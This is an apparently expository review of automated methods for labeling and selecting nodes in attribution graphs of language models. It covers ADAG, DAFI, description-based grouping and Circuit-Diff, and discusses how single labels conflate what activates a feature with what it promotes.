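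But the "Dallas Texas" group makes the two-step reasoning hard to see. The hand-made graph has separate groups for Dallas and Texas, whereas the automatic graph for this question has no group for Texas alone. The step from city to state, the main finding from the original circuit, now takes place inside one node.

The attribution profile probably encourages this because it records which parts of the input a node's activation depends on and which answers it affects, but not the steps in between. A neuron that recognizes Dallas and a later one that represents Texas can both depend on the word "Dallas" and both raise "Austin", so their profiles look alike even if one feeds the other. A "say Austin" neuron could match them too. Prompts that name several Texan cities, or ask for the governor as well as the capital, would help ADAG tell them apart.

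### From two descriptions to one label

ADAG describes the two sides separately, but Claude Opus 4.6 then merges both descriptions into a label of one to three words for the graph. Its instructions provide "not[...]" for suppression but no way to distinguish detecting a concept from promoting it, and they discourage vague words such as "promotion". In the one worked example, a group that fires mainly on "Dallas" and promotes "Texas" and Texan cities gets the label "Texas", which is much less informative than "Dallas → say Texas".

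The full descriptions are still available, and comparing them with the labels shows what the labels omit. For example, one group fires on the word "capital" and promotes the names of capital cities. Arora and colleagues label it "capital city first token" in one table and "capital cities" in another. The first label hints at an output, but the second could also describe a detector. The second label has the same ambiguity as the "capital cities / say a capital city" supernode in the hand-labeled Gemma graph.

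Losing a detail from a label can also reverse the prediction a reader draws from it. On a question about Georgia's capital, removing the group labeled "not[southern capitals]" made "Atlanta" less likely, although the label suggests the opposite. The model gave "Atlanta" 26.6% and "Georgia" 72.3%, while several other ablations with little apparent effect left "Atlanta" at about 33%. This could be because the group also suppresses the names of southern states, including "Georgia", as its output description states.

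The same thing happened in a larger model, Qwen3 32B. A group labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" sounds irrelevant to Dallas, but setting it to zero reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Arora and colleagues describe it in their text as a broad group for capitals, which fits the result much better than the label does.

ADAG's addition experiment allows a more complete check because the researchers traced all 10,000 two-digit problems. A group labeled "correct even operand sums" is active whenever the sum is even, including when both operands are odd, so the label misdescribes what activates the group. Another group, labeled "sums near 42", is also active for sums near 140. On 18 + 24, switching off any single group left 42 as the top answer. Switching off the even-sum group did raise the probabilities of 41 and 43 by a few percentage points, as expected if the group helps the model choose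 an even number.

### How often the two sides differ

Merging a feature's trigger and output would do little harm if the two usually had the same meaning. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often they do. Its agent, DAFI, writes three descriptions of a sparse autoencoder feature: what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are related. DAFI can design test inputs, amplify the feature in texts that activate it, and revise any description that fails a test.

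The input description has to predict both which texts activate the feature and which similar texts don't. The output description has to match the tokens whose logits rise and loses points for including any that fall. Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 passed both tests, and Liu and colleagues sorted these by how their two sides relate:

| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
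| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism → "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "Progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

The two sides had different meanings in 70.7% of cases, though a single label wouldn't mislead in all of them. For example, "tourism" gives a fair idea of a feature that promotes holiday destinations. Neuronpedia's label for another feature, "Isolation and individualism", is worse, because the feature promotes words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". Giving a labeling model both kinds of evidence doesn't solve this if the model has to write one phrase. Neuronpedia had both for a feature it labeled "Get it right", but the label doesn't mention that the feature promotes "first" and "attempt".

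The study covers SAE features rather than transcoder features. A language model helped sort them, and the authors reviewed the results. Two human experts largely agreed with the automatic ratings of the third descriptions on a sample of 40 features. These descriptions still call for some caution, because a good rating only means that the link makes sense given the evidence. It doesn't show which later features carry the effect from one side to the other.

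Testing a description against both a feature's inputs and its outputs is still unusual. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a labeling prompt that includes activating examples and promoted tokens to classify reasoning features as output, simple input or abstract features. But its accuracy test only checks whether a description identifies the text that activates the feature, so a description could be wrong about the output and still score perfectly.

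### Grouping by written description

In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Patel and colleagues group features by their written descriptions instead of their attributions. These descriptions cover both what activates a feature and what it promotes. For the Dallas prompt, the "Texas (state)" feature is described as firing on Texan places and tending to promote "Texas" and "TX". The "say 'governor'" feature is described as firing on the names of states and promoting "governor".

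However, a group's name can express only one role ("X", "say X" or "suppress X"). The "Texas (state)" feature both detects Texas and promotes the word "Texas", but its short label describes only what activates it. On a prompt whose answer is "Austin", the omitted role could favor a wrong answer.

This matters for the study's main result, that the pipeline found the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the right name appeared in a group's label, so "say Texas" would count as well as "Texas". On two of the other three prompts, the pipeline missed features that were in the graph, and on the third, the graph didn't contain them. The count shows that the pipeline finds the right concept, and the evidence on the concept's role comes from the interventions.

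On about 200 addition prompts, the pipeline produced 1,885 groups, and a language model judged that only 12 of their names described a step in the calculation. Most of the names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and 29% were of the "say a number" kind. Yet on 20 of the graphs from these prompts, a language model matched features to their groups 87% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

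They also ran their pipeline on MLP neurons, using ADAG's code to build the graphs. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so they described each sign separately. The pipeline placed 21.6% of neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, it found no group for Vermont. ADAG may be better suited to neurons because it can group them even if each one doesn't have a describable meaning.

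The main advantage of written descriptions is their low cost. A graph with 40 to 80 features takes about 47,000 tokens, or roughly five cents. DAFI uses about 760,000 tokens per feature, so a graph with 55 features would need around 42 million, although DAFI's descriptions could be reused in other graphs.

Annotating a graph cost five cents, so Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia. A language model picked ten for review, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features about rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest it was planning ahead. They didn't test this by changing the river features, which might just help the model predict "Fork".

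### Finding nodes by changing a fact

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, September 2026) looks for relevant nodes without using written labels. Friedman and Song point out that language models still write and score ADAG's labels. They instead make a small change to a model's weights so that it gives a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and compare the attribution graphs from before and after the change.

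Almost every node changed a little, so the researchers kept only those that changed more than nodes do on prompts about similar facts the edit wasn't meant to change, such as the locations of other landmarks in Paris. For the Eiffel Tower, the nodes that became active included one that fires on phrases like "in Rome, Italy" and another that promotes "Caesar" and "legion". The nodes that disappeared included one that fires on "Grand Palais at Paris" and promotes French words.

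The comparison also gives some evidence about the nodes' roles. The nodes that disappeared were mostly in late layers at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Many of the new nodes were in layers 7 to 10 at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", where the edit had changed how the model represents the building. But some nodes there also appeared after a dozen unrelated edits, so they probably reflect the editing method rather than the fact.

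Friedman and Song tested the top 5% of selected nodes on 24 edits. Activating the new nodes raised the new answer's logit by a median of 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of the graph's most influential nodes. For suppressing the old answer, their selection was hardly better than choosing nodes by influence alone. The edit also makes the transcoder less accurate on the fact under study, which limits how reliable the second graph is.

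### Tests that a labeling model may already know

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that explain circuits. It notes that explaining a circuit still mostly takes human analysis, even when software finds the circuit's parts. It also cites a finding that comparisons with published expert explanations are vulnerable to memorization.

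A labeling model might write "Texas" because the Dallas example was in its training data, not because the evidence supports it. The Dallas circuit has been public since March 2025, and both ADAG and the study by Patel and colleagues rely on similar questions about capitals, so this could affect their results. ADAG's description scores are less likely to be affected, since the simulator has to reproduce measured numbers. GPT-5 mini also almost never named the steps of the addition circuit, which was published in the same month as the Dallas one, and this is some evidence against a large effect.
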